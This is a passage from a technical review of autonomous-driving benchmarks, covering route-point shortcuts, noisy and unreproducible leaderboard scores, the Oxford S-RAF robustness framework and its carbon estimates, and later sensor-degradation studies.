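The test software also placed the route points farther ahead of the car than in the training data. The next point was typically 5 metres ahead in training, but 65 metres ahead in the test for UniAD and 17 for VAD. With the points moved closer as well, UniAD recovered to 26.06 and VAD rose to 59.32.

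With only ten routes in the subset, each one moves the success rate by ten points. On all 220 routes, UniAD scores 37.58 and VAD 46.18 with both corrections. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists the published scores as 45.81 for UniAD and 42.35 for VAD. The corrected and published scores come from separate runs, but they suggest that UniAD loses about 8 points on the full benchmark, compared with 27 on the subset. The smaller loss still puts UniAD behind VAD. The other six agents have their own controllers, and nobody has yet checked whether their route points match their training data.

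### The route-point shortcut

A blind car can score 48.57 because the route points give it a lot of information. In 2023, Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger at the University of Tübingen showed in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* that agents with sensors had also learned to exploit these points.

In the routes studied, the points were about 30 metres apart on average and always in the centre of the lane. The expert driver in the training data passes through every point, so an agent that copies the expert learns to steer towards the next one. This counteracts the build-up of small errors in imitation-trained agents, because it can bring a car that has drifted back to the centre.

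Jaeger and colleagues measured the effect by training two versions of an agent called TransFuser. One received the position of the next point on the route, and the other received only a command such as "turn right". In two towns absent from the training data, the version given positions completed 84 per cent of the distance and never left the route. The version given only commands completed 56 per cent and left the route 0.86 times per kilometre.

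Much of these agents' recovery from their own mistakes came from exact map positions fed to them as they drove, even though they were classed as map-free. High route completion was therefore weaker evidence than it seemed that they could recover on their own. The map positions had a smaller effect on the driving score, which was 39 with them and 32 without, a difference within the variation between training runs. With a simpler agent, AIM, they raised route completion from 50 to 86 per cent but left the driving score unchanged, because the car drove further but also committed more infractions.

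The shortcut is dangerous when the next point lies beyond a bend. Jaeger and colleagues observed TransFuser and another agent, TCP, steering straight for such a point and cutting across the oncoming lane. TransFuser's internal map showed the road correctly at the time, so the agent had perceived the bend but still steered wrongly. Part of the cause was a step that averaged the whole scene into a single summary and lost information about where things were. Replacing that step cut collisions with fixed objects from 1.04 to 0.55 per kilometre, and training on shifted and rotated camera views brought them down to 0.10.

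Jaeger and colleagues found a similar unintended effect in how agents choose their speed. The expert drove at one of four set speeds, but when TransFuser was unsure which applied, it chose a speed in between. It therefore slowed down when uncertain, even though it hadn't learned to be cautious. When the researchers made an agent commit to the most likely speed instead, collisions with vehicles rose from 0.70 to 1.25 per kilometre.

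### Failed reproductions and noisy scores

The same group tried to reproduce the best results on the first CARLA leaderboard by submitting the code that the winning teams had released. The appendix to *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* gives the outcome:

| Agent | Reported driving score | Score with released code |
|---|---|---|
| InterFuser | 76 | 34 |
| TCP | 70 | 48 |
| LAV | 62 | 25 |
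| TransFuser | 61 | 55 |

Only TransFuser's gap was small enough to be explained by chance. LAV's software ran out of memory after route 53, and the leaderboard gave every later route a zero without reporting an error. If all 47 remaining routes scored zero, LAV had an average score of about 47 on the first 53 routes. The cause of the gaps for InterFuser and TCP is unknown. The leaderboard could rerun a submitted program, but it could not ensure that the released code was the code that had earned the score.

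Jaeger and colleagues also report that the organisers provided no official validation routes and that none of the substitutes researchers devised could reliably predict a leaderboard result. For example, one set of changes raised an agent's score by 19 points on the secret routes but lowered it by 2 on public ones. Submissions waited up to three weeks for an available server and then took more than four days to run.

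Agents can also fail at tasks that the benchmark used to develop them doesn't score. PlanT's developers used a benchmark that ignored stop signs, and PlanT ran 1.87 stop signs per kilometre on routes that counted them. Testing agents in the towns where they were trained hides other failures. When Jaeger and colleagues added the two test towns to the training data of their own agent, TF++, its score rose from 70 to 90, close to the expert's 94. *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) points out that Longest6 tests in the training towns by design. Jaeger and colleagues now maintain a guide called *Common Mistakes in Benchmarking Autonomous Driving*, which they recommend to newcomers on the *external resources* page of their LEAD project.

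Even if a test has no flaws, the same agent can score differently each time it runs. *On the Choice of Data for Efficient Training and Validation* (Klingner, 2022) describes CARLA as significantly non-deterministic. In the version that Jaeger and colleagues used, one source of this was the program that moves the other traffic. LEAD's *FAQ* page gives the typical variation between runs of the same agent as 1 to 2 points on Bench2Drive and 5 to 7 on Longest6 v2, whereas Wang and colleagues assume about 5 points for Bench2Drive. Scores should vary more on Longest6 v2 because it has fewer routes to average over and each route is longer. *PlanT 2.0* (2025) gives their length as 1.5 km, about ten times that of Bench2Drive's routes.

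If scores from single runs on Longest6 have a standard deviation of 6 points, the difference between two agents with one run each has a standard deviation of 6 × √2, or 8.5 points, so an 8-point lead could easily be luck. Averaging nine runs per agent reduces that standard deviation to 2.8 points. Training adds more variation, because the same network drives differently when retrained from a different random start. Across three trainings, TransFuser's score had a standard deviation of 9 points and TF++'s had one of 6. Careful studies therefore repeat both training and testing. The ensemble diffusion study trained each agent three times and tested each trained version nine times.

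Many published scores come from a single run. The record Bench2Drive score of 97.71 is only 0.69 points higher than that of the privileged agent PDM-Lite. Scores usually vary by more than that between runs, although they probably vary less for agents this close to 100.

### Whether open-loop scores predict closed-loop driving

If closed-loop tests are this slow and noisy, an easily computed open-loop score that predicted their results would be very useful. In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) made an early attempt to find one. They trained 45 networks to steer in CARLA, measured how much each network's steering differed from an expert's on recorded drives, and then tested the networks' driving in a town and weather not used in training.

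The correlation between mean squared steering error and the share of trips completed was only 0.39 in absolute value. This figure excludes the half of the models with the worst open-loop results. Excluding them tends to weaken a correlation, but developers have to choose from the better half. Two networks had similar errors, yet one crashed on every trip and the other finished most of them. The one that crashed had made a brief, large error in a turn, which hardly affected its average.

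The correlation rose to 0.77 when Codevilla and colleagues improved the test data by adding views from cameras pointing 30 degrees to either side. Those views resemble what a car's camera records when the car has turned off course, so they test whether the network can steer back.

Wang and colleagues asked the same question about current benchmarks. They collected published results for agents tested on both NAVSIM and Bench2Drive, found eight complete pairs, and compared them using rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists have the same order.

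| NAVSIM measure | Rank correlation with Bench2Drive driving score |
|---|---|
| Full score (PDMS) | 0.90 |
| Progress | 0.83 |
| Staying in the drivable area | 0.71 |
| Time to collision | 0.59 |
| No at-fault collision | 0.45 |

The older measure, distance from the recorded path, did much worse. Wang and colleagues report a correlation of −0.36 across seven agents, whereas a useful error measure would come close to −1. The values they print give a correlation of about −0.14, which strengthens their point.

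NAVSIM's score is a far better guide than displacement error, but it is hard to say how good from only eight agents. By a standard approximation, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.98. The agents also differ in sensors, network size and training data.

It is more worrying for safety that the collision score is the weakest predictor of the four measures listed separately. Wang and colleagues got the same 0.90 from progress and drivable area alone. One reason is that the agents' collision scores all lie between 97.8 and 99.5, so they barely distinguish the agents. SafeDrive, which had the best results for collisions, drivable area and time to collision, came third on NAVSIM but fifth on Bench2Drive.

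Wang and colleagues blame SafeDrive's caution, which they say led to penalties for slow driving. But by their own account, the Bench2Drive scores they used exclude those penalties, so caution could have lowered the score only through missed time limits or blocked routes. Even a NAVSIM score that predicted the driving score perfectly would omit everything the driving score omits, including impact speed and near misses.

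Open-loop scores may work better for comparing versions of a single design. Wang and colleagues cite a 2025 report in which Waymo researchers enlarged one family of models and found that closed-loop failures fell predictably with open-loop error. The relationship did not hold between families.

### Planners from three leaderboards on one platform

In *Benchmarking Autonomous Driving Planners Across Leaderboards*, Atasever, Reina Corona and colleagues (2025) tested whether planners that do well on one leaderboard also do well on another. They ran eight planners under CARLA's 2.1 scoring. Six came from work on CARLA, and a seventh, Diffusion-Planner, came from nuPlan. The eighth, MTR, predicts the movements of road users and had won a Waymo prediction challenge in 2022. They added a controller to MTR so that it could drive.

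| Planner | Driving score, whole routes | Driving score, single scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| PlanT 2.0 (privileged) | 75.1 | 53.0 |
| CaRL (privileged) | 74.4 | 42.8 |
| PDM-Lite (privileged) | 72.0 | 53.1 |
| TF++ | 53.6 | 55.9 |
| Diffusion-Planner | 27.6 | 29.8 |
| InterFuser | 25.4 | 25.5 |
| TCP | 21.9 | 14.7 |
| MTR with controller | 20.4 | 30.4 |

The two planners from outside leaderboards did badly in CARLA, but this is weak evidence that their original rankings were wrong. MTR had won a contest in prediction, which is a different task from driving. Both networks had learned from real traffic, and Atasever and colleagues had to convert CARLA's data into formats the networks could read. MTR's controller also lacked some traffic rules. On whole routes, MTR completed 90 per cent of the distance, with an infraction penalty of 0.20. One planner from each outside leaderboard is too few to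 show whether a ranking carries over.

Rankings did shift within CARLA, where TF++ came fourth on whole routes and first on single scenarios. Atasever and colleagues conclude that privileged data helps most on long drives, where errors accumulate. That conclusion depends heavily on one odd result. TF++ scored 2.5 on Longest6 after covering less than 5 per cent of the distance, while its developers had reported about 69 on an older setup. Atasever and colleagues do not explain the low score, and a software fault seems at least as likely as bad driving. On the other three route sets, TF++ averages 70.6 and PlanT 2.0 averages 76.6, so excluding Longest6 shrinks the gap from 21 points to 6.

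Their results for obstacles are more robust. In scenarios with roadworks, accidents, parked vehicles and opening doors, no planner averaged more than 36 points. The privileged planners were given the exact positions of all these objects, so their failures came from decision-making and control.

### Scoring the quality of driving

Some researchers have tried to replace the driving score. *Quantitative Evaluation of Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2021), by a team at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the US, proposed a measure called QED. It scores how well a driver stays in the centre of the lane, avoids weaving, keeps to the speed limit and avoids collisions. The team wanted to capture more kinds of behaviour and to compare the severity of different failures.

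A test compared QED with human judges, who rated 30 drivers in six simulated towns. Where good and bad drivers were easy to tell apart, QED's correlation with the judges was 0.96, the same as the judges' correlation with each other. In harder cases, it was 0.84, compared with 0.78 among the judges.

QED would detect speeding, which CARLA's score does not count. But QED's agreement with judges shows only that it reflects what people regard as good driving. If no pedestrian steps out, people watching a simulated drive may not notice that a car passed a parked bus too fast to stop for one.

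### The case for leaderboards

Researchers found most of these faults because the benchmarks are public. When CARLA's *release 0.8.2* (2018) introduced a redefined driving benchmark, its developers complained that researchers lacked open tools for rigorous testing. A shared set of routes and rules lets a second team repeat a test and dispute the result. Jia and colleagues created Bench2Drive because the open-loop tests that were then the norm could not fully reflect how agents drive, and other researchers could then audit the new benchmark.

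Competition also produced rapid progress. According to Jaeger and colleagues, who are among the first CARLA leaderboard's sharper critics, its top scores rose from about 10 to between 70 and 80 in three years. Some of that rise came from the route-point shortcut, which they could identify only because the leading teams had published their code.

Outsiders can often help fix the problems they find in leaderboards. Zimmerlin and colleagues reported that stopping early raised scores, and CARLA changed its scoring formula within months. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues plan to release code that recalculates comfort from saved drives without rerunning the simulator. Atasever and colleagues updated three older agents to run on a newer version of CARLA so that others can test them there.

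Repairs can take a long time, though. Researchers used Bench2Drive's comfort score for more than two years before the audit appeared, and papers from that period still contain the faulty numbers.

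## A leaderboard for responsible AI: the Oxford framework and its results

Even without these flaws, a driving score would only describe driving with clean, working sensors. On real streets, mud can splash onto a lens, part of a lidar can stop working, and tall buildings can make satellite positioning less accurate. Omeiza and colleagues, a team from Oxford and three other British universities, built S-RAF to measure how much an agent's driving worsens under such conditions. The framework runs the agent on the same route in CARLA repeatedly, with a different fault each time, and compares the driving scores. It also estimates the carbon dioxide emissions from running the agent. The team published S-RAF in November 2024 and based a public competition on it, the CARLA RAI Challenge.

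### The case for another leaderboard

Omeiza and colleagues complain that companies building autonomous vehicles share little about their safety tests and that many use their own metrics, so a regulator cannot fairly compare their products. The CARLA leaderboard allows comparison, but the team calls it "mainly performance-focused".

Researchers already had general tools for testing how robust a neural network is. Most accept only one kind of input, such as images, whereas a driving agent combines several sensors and pursues a goal over many minutes. Many also look for tiny artificial changes to pixels that fool a network. Formal verification, which tries to prove mathematically that a network's output stays within certain bounds, doesn't scale to the large networks in driving agents.

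S-RAF focuses on naturally occurring problems, such as dirt, bad weather and failing hardware. Its developers want agents to avoid collisions and traffic violations and also to handle unforeseen events "gracefully". If one camera fails, for example, the others should make up for it without creating a safety risk.

### How S-RAF simulates each disturbance

For dirt, leaves or snow on a camera lens, the software multiplies the image by a mask:

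I_occluded(x, y) = I_original(x, y) × (1 − M(x, y))

I is the value of the pixel at position (x, y). M is 1 where something covers the lens and 0 elsewhere, so the covered pixels turn black. Black patches are a simplification, because real dirt is too close to the lens to be in focus and tends to smear the image. S-RAF simulates dirt on the lidar in the same way, with a three-dimensional mask that blanks out part of the point cloud. It uses CARLA's built-in settings for rain and other bad weather.

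A faulty camera produces "salt and pepper" noise, meaning scattered white and black pixels. The formula Omeiza and colleagues print for this noise cannot be right. It turns a pixel black with probability p and white with probability 1 − p, and leaves it unchanged "otherwise". These probabilities add up to 1, so every pixel would turn black or white and none of the original image would remain. The usual version makes both probabilities small, so most pixels stay unchanged.

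The three-dimensional lidar that the challenge provides scans with 64 laser beams. To simulate a hardware failure, the software deletes the readings from some arbitrarily chosen beams.

Three other sensors get random errors: the satellite receiver, the inertial unit (which measures acceleration and rotation) and the speedometer. The software adds a number n to the true reading S:

Ŝ = S + n, where n ~ U(−N, N)

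U(−N, N) means that every value between −N and N is equally likely. These errors average to zero, so an agent can remove much of the noise by smoothing its readings over time. By contrast, a satellite receiver between tall buildings can be wrong by several metres in the same direction for many seconds, which is harder to correct.

Corner cases are extreme situations on the road, such as debris or a pedestrian who crosses outside a crosswalk. The framework groups them with data drift, the gradual form of distribution shift. A proper drift test has to use data that differ from the agent's training data, so it depends on developers documenting what the training data contained. The published results have a column for drift but none for corner cases.

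The paper doesn't give the severity of any disturbance: how much of the lens the mask covered, how many lidar beams failed, or how large N was. The results therefore can't show which sensor is most vulnerable in general, because a severe fault of one kind may do more damage than a mild fault of another. Later researchers have treated severity as a separate variable. *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation* (2026), for example, includes faults more severe than any in the agent's training.

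### From single runs to a robustness score

S-RAF calculates its ranking in four steps:

1. The agent drives the route without a disturbance and gets an ordinary driving score, D.
2. It drives the route again under each variant of a condition. If the condition is weather and there are three kinds of weather, it drives three times. The lowest of those scores becomes D_j, the score for condition j.
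3. The robustness ratio for the condition is s_j = D_j / D.
4. The robustness driving score (RDS) is the mean of D_j over all m conditions, and agents rank by this number.

Suppose an agent scores 50 on an undisturbed run and 40, 25 and 30 in three kinds of weather. Its weather score is 25, the lowest of the three, and its robustness ratio for weather is 25/50, or 0.5. Using the worst run makes sense for safety because an average would let good driving in drizzle and mist offset a crash in heavy rain.

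Since D_j equals s_j × D, the last step is the same as

RDS = D × (s_1 + s_2 + … + s_m) / m

The ranking number, RDS, is thus the ordinary driving score multiplied by the average robustness ratio. An agent can raise its rank by losing less of its score under disturbance, but also by driving better in good conditions while remaining just as fragile. It makes some sense to combine the two, because people near a car in the rain care how well it drives then, regardless of how it drives in sunshine. But a higher RDS alone is not evidence that an agent has become more robust.

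The framework also inherits the driving score's multiplied penalties, with the same factors as version 2.0 of the CARLA leaderboard, so a fault that stops an agent that drives badly can raise its score. The earlier example agent hits ten vehicles per route and scores 0.6. If dirt on the lens made it stop after a fifth of the way, its score would rise to 7.2, a robustness ratio of 12.

More seriously for safety, the score treats a cautious response as a failure. Suppose all of an agent's cameras fail a tenth of the way along the route. Stopping is surely a more graceful way to handle the fault than driving on blind, but an agent that pulls over and stops scores at most 10, while one that drives on, hits one pedestrian and reaches the destination scores 50.

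### Three agents from 2020 to 2022

Omeiza and colleagues tested one agent from each of the 2020, 2021 and 2022 CARLA challenges, choosing the highest-scoring one whose developers had released enough material for others to run it. LBC (from *Learning by Cheating*) and NEAT use cameras but no lidar, while InterFuser uses both. All three predate the agents that now lead Bench2Drive, so their results don't describe current systems.

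| | LBC (2020) | NEAT (2021) | InterFuser (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving score, undisturbed | 12.5 | 19.5 | 54.4 |
| Robustness driving score | 8.3 | 12.3 | 34.5 |
| Average route completion | 28% | 33% | 52% |
| **Robustness ratios** | | | |
| Camera occlusion | 0.241 | 0.145 | 0.932 |
| Camera noise | 0.472 | 0.001 | 0.239 |
| Lidar occlusion | – | – | 0.290 |
| Dead lidar beams | – | – | 0.804 |
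| Weather | 0.216 | 0.723 | 0.239 |
| Data drift | 0.999 | 0.978 | 0.999 |
| Satellite position noise | 0.999 | 0.570 | 0.546 |
| Inertial unit noise | 0.693 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Speedometer noise | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.668 |
| **Mean ratio, all conditions** | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| **Mean ratio, seven shared conditions** | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.66 |

The first three rows and the individual ratios come from the published results. The two rows of means follow from them by simple averaging.

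Omeiza and colleagues conclude that robustness and safe driving improved over the three years. The robustness driving score rose from 8.3 to 34.5, but the mean ratios didn't rise, and each of the three agents lost a little over a third of its driving score to the disturbances. InterFuser's robustness driving score is 4.2 times LBC's and its ordinary driving score is 4.3 times LBC's, so skill in undisturbed driving accounts for the whole difference in their robustness scores.

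Greater driving skill still helped, since InterFuser scored about 13 points in each of its two worst conditions, camera noise and weather, slightly more than LBC scored with nothing wrong. The agents had become better drivers in good and bad conditions, but no less sensitive to faults. This finding is tentative because the test covered only three agents on one route, and it could have missed a moderate trend in sensitivity in either direction.

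All three agents also fail to meet the framework's own definition of robustness, which rules out collisions and violations. Dividing the robustness driving score by route completion gives a rough average infraction penalty for the disturbed runs of 0.29 for LBC, 0.37 for NEAT and 0.66 for InterFuser. Under the challenge's rules, hitting one pedestrian and one vehicle produces a penalty of 0.30. LBC therefore lost about as many points as it would for those two collisions, and on average it covered little more than a quarter of the route.

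### What the individual ratios can show

Camera noise did the most damage, with an average ratio of 0.24 across the three agents. Omeiza and colleagues describe the camera as the sensor least tolerant of faults. This is plausible because the agents depend on cameras, but the severity of the noise is unknown, which limits the comparison.

NEAT's ratio of 0.001 corresponds to a driving score of about 0.02 out of 100. To score that low over the full route, it would have needed about 17 vehicle collisions, so it probably hardly moved. For a car that can no longer see, standing still may well be the safest option, unless it is blocking fast traffic. But an agent that set off and crashed within the first few metres could get a similar ratio, and the published numbers don't distinguish the two cases.

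InterFuser kept 93 per cent of its score when something covered part of the camera image but only 24 per cent under pixel noise. This may be because the other cameras and the lidar can fill in a missing region, while noise across the whole image corrupts everything the network takes from it. Adding lidar also introduced a new weakness, since lidar occlusion reduced InterFuser's score to 29 per cent.

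Noise in the satellite position cut the scores of NEAT and InterFuser almost in half but barely changed LBC's. Wong and colleagues list route points among the inputs of NEAT and InterFuser but not of LBC. If the car misjudges its own position, the next route point appears to lie in the wrong direction, and an agent that relies on the shortcut described by Jaeger and colleagues will steer the wrong way. LBC's ratio of 0.999 may therefore reflect little use of the signal rather than robustness to noise.

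Drift hardly affected any of the three agents. Either they coped well with unfamiliar traffic, or the traffic wasn't unfamiliar enough to test them. The second seems more likely, because even without drift, the route was complicated and full of traffic, and the agents drove it badly.

LBC has the highest mean ratio over all conditions, but Omeiza and colleagues warn against reading much into this. It completed just 28 per cent of the route on average, and they conclude that it seems neither safe nor capable. It usually gets stuck at the same junction, so an unreliable speedometer can do little to worsen its performance.

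The team also ran CARLA's own NPC agent, which follows conventional driving rules and is privileged, meaning that it has perfect knowledge of its surroundings. It scored 26.7, more than LBC and NEAT, but completed only 38 per cent of the route. Perfect knowledge of the surroundings was therefore not enough to drive this route well, and many of the points that agents lost there may have had nothing to do with perception.

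### One route and the luck of the worst run

All of these figures come from a single route. CARLA's results vary between runs of the same agent, and with no other routes to average over, the timing of one cyclist can determine the result.

Taking the lowest score amplifies this effect. An agent unaffected by bad weather might average 54 points, with a standard deviation of 15 between runs. If S-RAF tests it once, its expected score is 54, but the lowest of three runs will average about 41, and the lowest of ten about 31. Its robustness ratio would be roughly 0.76 or 0.57, although the weather made no difference. A condition with many variants will therefore look more harmful than an equally harmful condition with one, unless testers also repeat the undisturbed run equally often and take its minimum.

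Chance should also raise some ratios above 1, but none of the 23 published ratios is, and seven are exactly 0.999. The software may cap the ratio, or it may include the undisturbed run when it takes the minimum. Some disturbed runs may also have ended at the same place with the same infractions as the undisturbed run. With a cap, lucky runs could not offset unlucky ones, and the mean ratios would be too low.

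Adding routes would not fix the problem under the current rules, because S-RAF would also take the lowest score across routes. An agent that scores 80 on nine routes and 10 on the tenth would get 10 for every condition, even if the disturbances had no effect. Its robustness driving score would be 10, and it would rank below an agent that scores 15 everywhere.

S-RAF also skips tests for sensors that an agent lacks, so InterFuser faced nine conditions and the other agents faced seven. On the seven shared conditions, InterFuser's robustness driving score would have been 35.9 instead of 34.5. The difference is small, but when scores are close, a team could move up the ranking by removing a fragile sensor, even one that helps the car avoid collisions.

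### The carbon estimate

For environmental sustainability, S-RAF estimates the emissions from the computing that an agent needs while driving:

CO₂ emissions = CI × E

E is the electricity consumed in kilowatt-hours. CI is the carbon intensity of the local grid, the amount of CO₂ its power stations emit per kilowatt-hour. The framework uses CodeCarbon, an open-source tool that samples the power draw of a computer's components and adds it up over time.

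| Agent | CO₂ per second | CO₂ per route | Implied power |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPC agent (privileged) | 0.0005 | 0.09 | 4 W |
| LBC | 0.0133 | 4.6 | 101 W |
| NEAT | 0.0206 | 7.5 | 156 W |
| InterFuser | 0.0341 | 12.4 | 258 W |

Omeiza and colleagues label the emissions as kilograms, but they must be grams. The last column treats them as grams and converts them to electrical power using 475 grams per kilowatt-hour, the world-average carbon intensity that CodeCarbon's *Methodology* gives as the tool's final fallback. This puts InterFuser at 258 watts, and a few hundred watts is typical of a computer with a strong graphics card. If the figures were kilograms, InterFuser would draw 258 kilowatts.

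Emissions per second rose by a factor of 2.6 from LBC to InterFuser. The team links the increase to growing robustness and to the tendency of larger models to perform better. Because the robustness ratios stayed flat, the increase is more plausibly linked to driving skill, but three agents with different designs can't establish a general relationship.

Emissions per second also don't account for how far the car gets. A stuck agent keeps computing until the simulator ends the run. Dividing emissions per route by average route completion gives about 16 grams per full route length driven for LBC, 23 for NEAT and 24 for InterFuser. By this measure, InterFuser emits about one and a half times as much as LBC and hardly more than NEAT.

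An agent's emissions can depend more on where it runs than on how it works. Among US states, CodeCarbon lists carbon intensities from 24 grams per kilowatt-hour in Vermont to 893 in West Virginia, so moving a program from Vermont to West Virginia would multiply its emissions by 37. The challenge was hosted on AWS, Amazon's cloud service, which doesn't publish carbon intensities for its regions, so CodeCarbon uses a figure for the machine's location or the world average. Ranking agents by energy use instead of emissions would avoid this problem.

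The energy measurement also has weaknesses. S-RAF is supposed to track only the agent's process, but the current version of CodeCarbon can separate processes only for the main processor and memory. It counts all the energy a graphics card uses, so if the agent shares a card with CARLA, the estimate includes the energy for rendering the simulated town. When a computer has no hardware energy counters, CodeCarbon estimates the processor's power. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* reports that such estimates were off by between −60 and +190 per cent on the machines its developers checked.

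The indicator also leaves out the emissions from training the network, manufacturing the computer and battery, and moving the car. It can help a developer choose between two agents that drive equally well, but it is a poor estimate of a driverless car's emissions.

### Transparency without a score

Omeiza and colleagues distinguish three forms of transparency. Process-based transparency means developers release their code, network weights and documentation. An agent has output-based transparency if it explains its decisions in a way people can understand. Method-based transparency depends on the agent's design, and the team assumes a modular agent is easier to understand than an end-to-end one.

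They checked the three agents against a list of such features. All three were end-to-end designs that came with code, weights, documentation and a technical report, and none explained its decisions. The only difference was that the developers of NEAT and InterFuser, but not LBC, had used techniques to make their networks easier to interpret.

The agents got good marks for documentation because the team had picked ones that outsiders could run. The checklist might separate agents better in an open competition. Because the assessment was qualitative and "quite subjective", the team kept it out of the framework's indicators. That was sensible, because publishing a model card doesn't mean anyone can find out why a car failed to brake.

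### What became of the challenge

The team could test only a handful of agents because few developers release their code, and it hoped a competition would bring in more. AWS's *Accelerating agent-based simulation for autonomous driving*, which two of the Oxford researchers co-wrote, gave the challenge dates as 10 April to 9 July 2024. The CARLA RAI Challenge website later listed new dates, 2 September to 30 November, with the workshop for presenting results still to be confirmed.

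Teams had to package their agent, upload it through the competition platform EvalAI and fill in a short questionnaire, according to the CARLA RAI Challenge's *Submitting an Agent*. The organisers judged transparency from participants' own answers and supporting evidence. Agents could use up to four cameras and one lidar, and drove on secret routes.

The CARLA RAI Challenge used the code of CARLA's first leaderboard, which had 10 types of scenario, although the main competition had already moved to version 2.0, which had 38. This made it easy to enter agents from 2020 to 2022, but teams with newer agents would have had to adapt them to an outdated simulator. For beginners, the challenge recommended a starter kit based on *Learning by Cheating*, the approach behind the weakest of the three agents in the team's own test. Its set-up guide still contains two reminders to update a link.

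No list of entries, winners or results from the challenge appears to be public, and it is unclear whether anyone took part. The Oxford Robotics Institute's page on the project that funded the work, *Responsible AI for Long-term Trustworthy Autonomous Systems (RAILS)*, has nothing on the challenge either. The only published S-RAF scores that are easy to find are still those for the three agents in the 2024 paper.

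In 2025, Wong and colleagues cited the challenge as a model for a leaderboard they want for deliberate attacks on driving agents. They wrote that the challenge compares agents on "bias and environmental impact", but S-RAF does not measure bias. They reported no results from the challenge.

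## Experiments that disturb sensors, instructions and surroundings

Since the S-RAF tests, researchers have tested newer agents and usually stated how severe the disturbances were. They have also disturbed things that S-RAF does not cover, such as computer memory and the agent's instructions. One team ran its tests in a real car on a public street.

### Damaged cameras and lidars in closed-loop driving

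In August 2026, *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation* reported tests on CARLA's 36 Longest6 routes with a damaged camera, a damaged lidar or both. For each route, the researchers drew one of eight camera faults, such as mud, glare or motion blur, and one of five lidar faults, such as a blocked wedge of the field of view. The fault lasted the whole route. They measured severity as the average damage across the sensor's view, from 0 to 100 per cent. Mud damaged 5 to 30 per cent of the image in training, but sometimes more than half in the tests.

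The new agent, VG-SAF, estimates how unreliable each patch of the camera image and the lidar map is. It multiplies the information from each patch by exp(−ηV), where V is the estimated unreliability and η is a positive number learned in training. This greatly reduces the influence of a muddy patch without reducing that of the rest of the image. TransFuser combines camera and lidar data without estimating how unreliable each patch is.

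| Driving score | Camera damaged | Lidar damaged | Both damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| VG-SAF | 42.6 | 44.9 | 38.2 |
| TransFuser | 32.1 | 36.4 | 24.5 |
| Both sensors, fixed equal weights | 14.7 | 16.2 | 10.8 |
| Camera only | 18.4 | – | – |
| Lidar only | – | 16.8 | – |

VG-SAF leads TransFuser by 10.5, 8.5 and 13.7 points. Each score is an average of three runs with a standard deviation of 5 to 7 points, so the leads are about 1.9, 1.7 and 2.6 times their standard errors. An advantage is likely, but its size is uncertain. VG-SAF had also trained on the same thirteen types of fault, though on other routes, so the test mainly measures resistance to familiar faults. Even VG-SAF's infraction penalty averaged only about 0.5, which is what one pedestrian collision on each 1.5 km route would produce.

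The paper reports no score for undamaged sensors, so readers cannot calculate robustness ratios from its results or tell whether two faults together do more harm than the sum of their separate effects. If TransFuser's score with undamaged sensors is D, camera damage lowers it by D − 32.1 points and lidar damage by D − 36.4. If these losses simply added up, the score with both sensors damaged would be 68.5 − D. The measured score was 24.5, so the combined loss equals the sum if D is 44, exceeds it if D is lower, and is smaller if D is higher.

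Combined faults are worth testing because they often share a cause. If a camera and a lidar each failed independently on one trip in 100, both would fail on one trip in 10,000. But heavy rain affects both at once, so joint failures should be much more common. Most disturbance studies still test one fault at a time, which makes it easier to tell what caused a failure.

The researchers also left out a useful comparison between a lidar-only agent and an agent that uses both lidar and a damaged camera. Camera damage doesn't affect the lidar-only agent, so the comparison would show whether combining the sensors is better than switching off the damaged one. They tested the single-sensor agents only with their own sensor damaged.

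### Dirty lenses in recorded scenes

In *PriorEye*, Yeon, Ramtoula and De Martini (2026) simulated dirty camera lenses by laying transparent pictures of real lens dirt over the camera images in the hard split of NAVSIM v2, a selection of difficult scenes. Their baseline was GTRS-Dense, an agent that scores many candidate paths and picks the best. They then added a module that gives the agent older Google Street View photographs of about the next 100 metres of its route.

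| Lens | GTRS-Dense | Drop | With street photographs | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 44.9 | – | 48.6 | – |
| Fingerprints | 40.0 | 10.9% | 45.1 | 7.2% |
| Handprints | 40.3 | 10.2% | 45.4 | 6.6% |
| Frost | 34.6 | 22.9% | 38.1 | 21.6% |
| Light mud | 42.3 | 5.8% | 47.9 | 1.4% |
| Heavy mud | 21.0 | 53.2% | 32.8 | 32.5% |

Heavy mud on the lens cuts the baseline's score by more than half. The photographs help most in this condition, raising the score by 11.8 points, compared with 3.7 points when the lens is clean. Under frost, the score falls by almost the same proportion with or without the photographs.

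The photographs can show an agent a stop sign or a bend that it can no longer see, but not a pedestrian who is crossing now, so a higher score with a muddy lens need not mean fewer collisions with people. They can also be out of date or show the wrong place. When Yeon and colleagues supplied images from 500 metres away, the score with a clean lens fell from 48.6 to 45.3. It stayed slightly above the baseline because the module had learned to give bad photographs little weight.

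### Why a poor driver can look robust

*RoboDriveVLM* (Liao, Qi and colleagues, 2025) compared language-driven models with two conventional end-to-end agents, UniAD and VAD. In an open-loop test, each model planned a three-second path for each of 5,689 moments from nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives, and software checked whether the path would have hit anything. The team simulated darkness, excess brightness, snow, fog, rain and motion blur, each at three severities.

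Their main safety measure, which they call mean corruption collision, is

MCC = (c_disturbed / c_clean) × (1 + invalid / total)

where c is the collision rate and "invalid" counts the times a model failed to produce a usable path. A value of 100 per cent means that the disturbance made no difference. The table averages the published collision rates over the six disturbances.

| Model | Collision rate, clean | Collision rate, disturbed | Ratio |
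|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.13% | 0.65% | 5.0 |
| VAD | 0.22% | 0.52% | 2.4 |
| DriveVLM (language) | 0.29% | 0.45% | 1.6 |
| OpenEMMA (language) | 0.58% | 0.56% | 1.0 |
| RoboDriveVLM, camera only (language) | 0.18% | 0.25% | 1.4 |
| RoboDriveVLM, with lidar and radar (language) | 0.14% | 0.18% | 1.3 |

The language-driven models are steadier by this measure. UniAD's collision rate rises fivefold on average and ninefold under motion blur, while the average rate for each language-driven model less than doubles.

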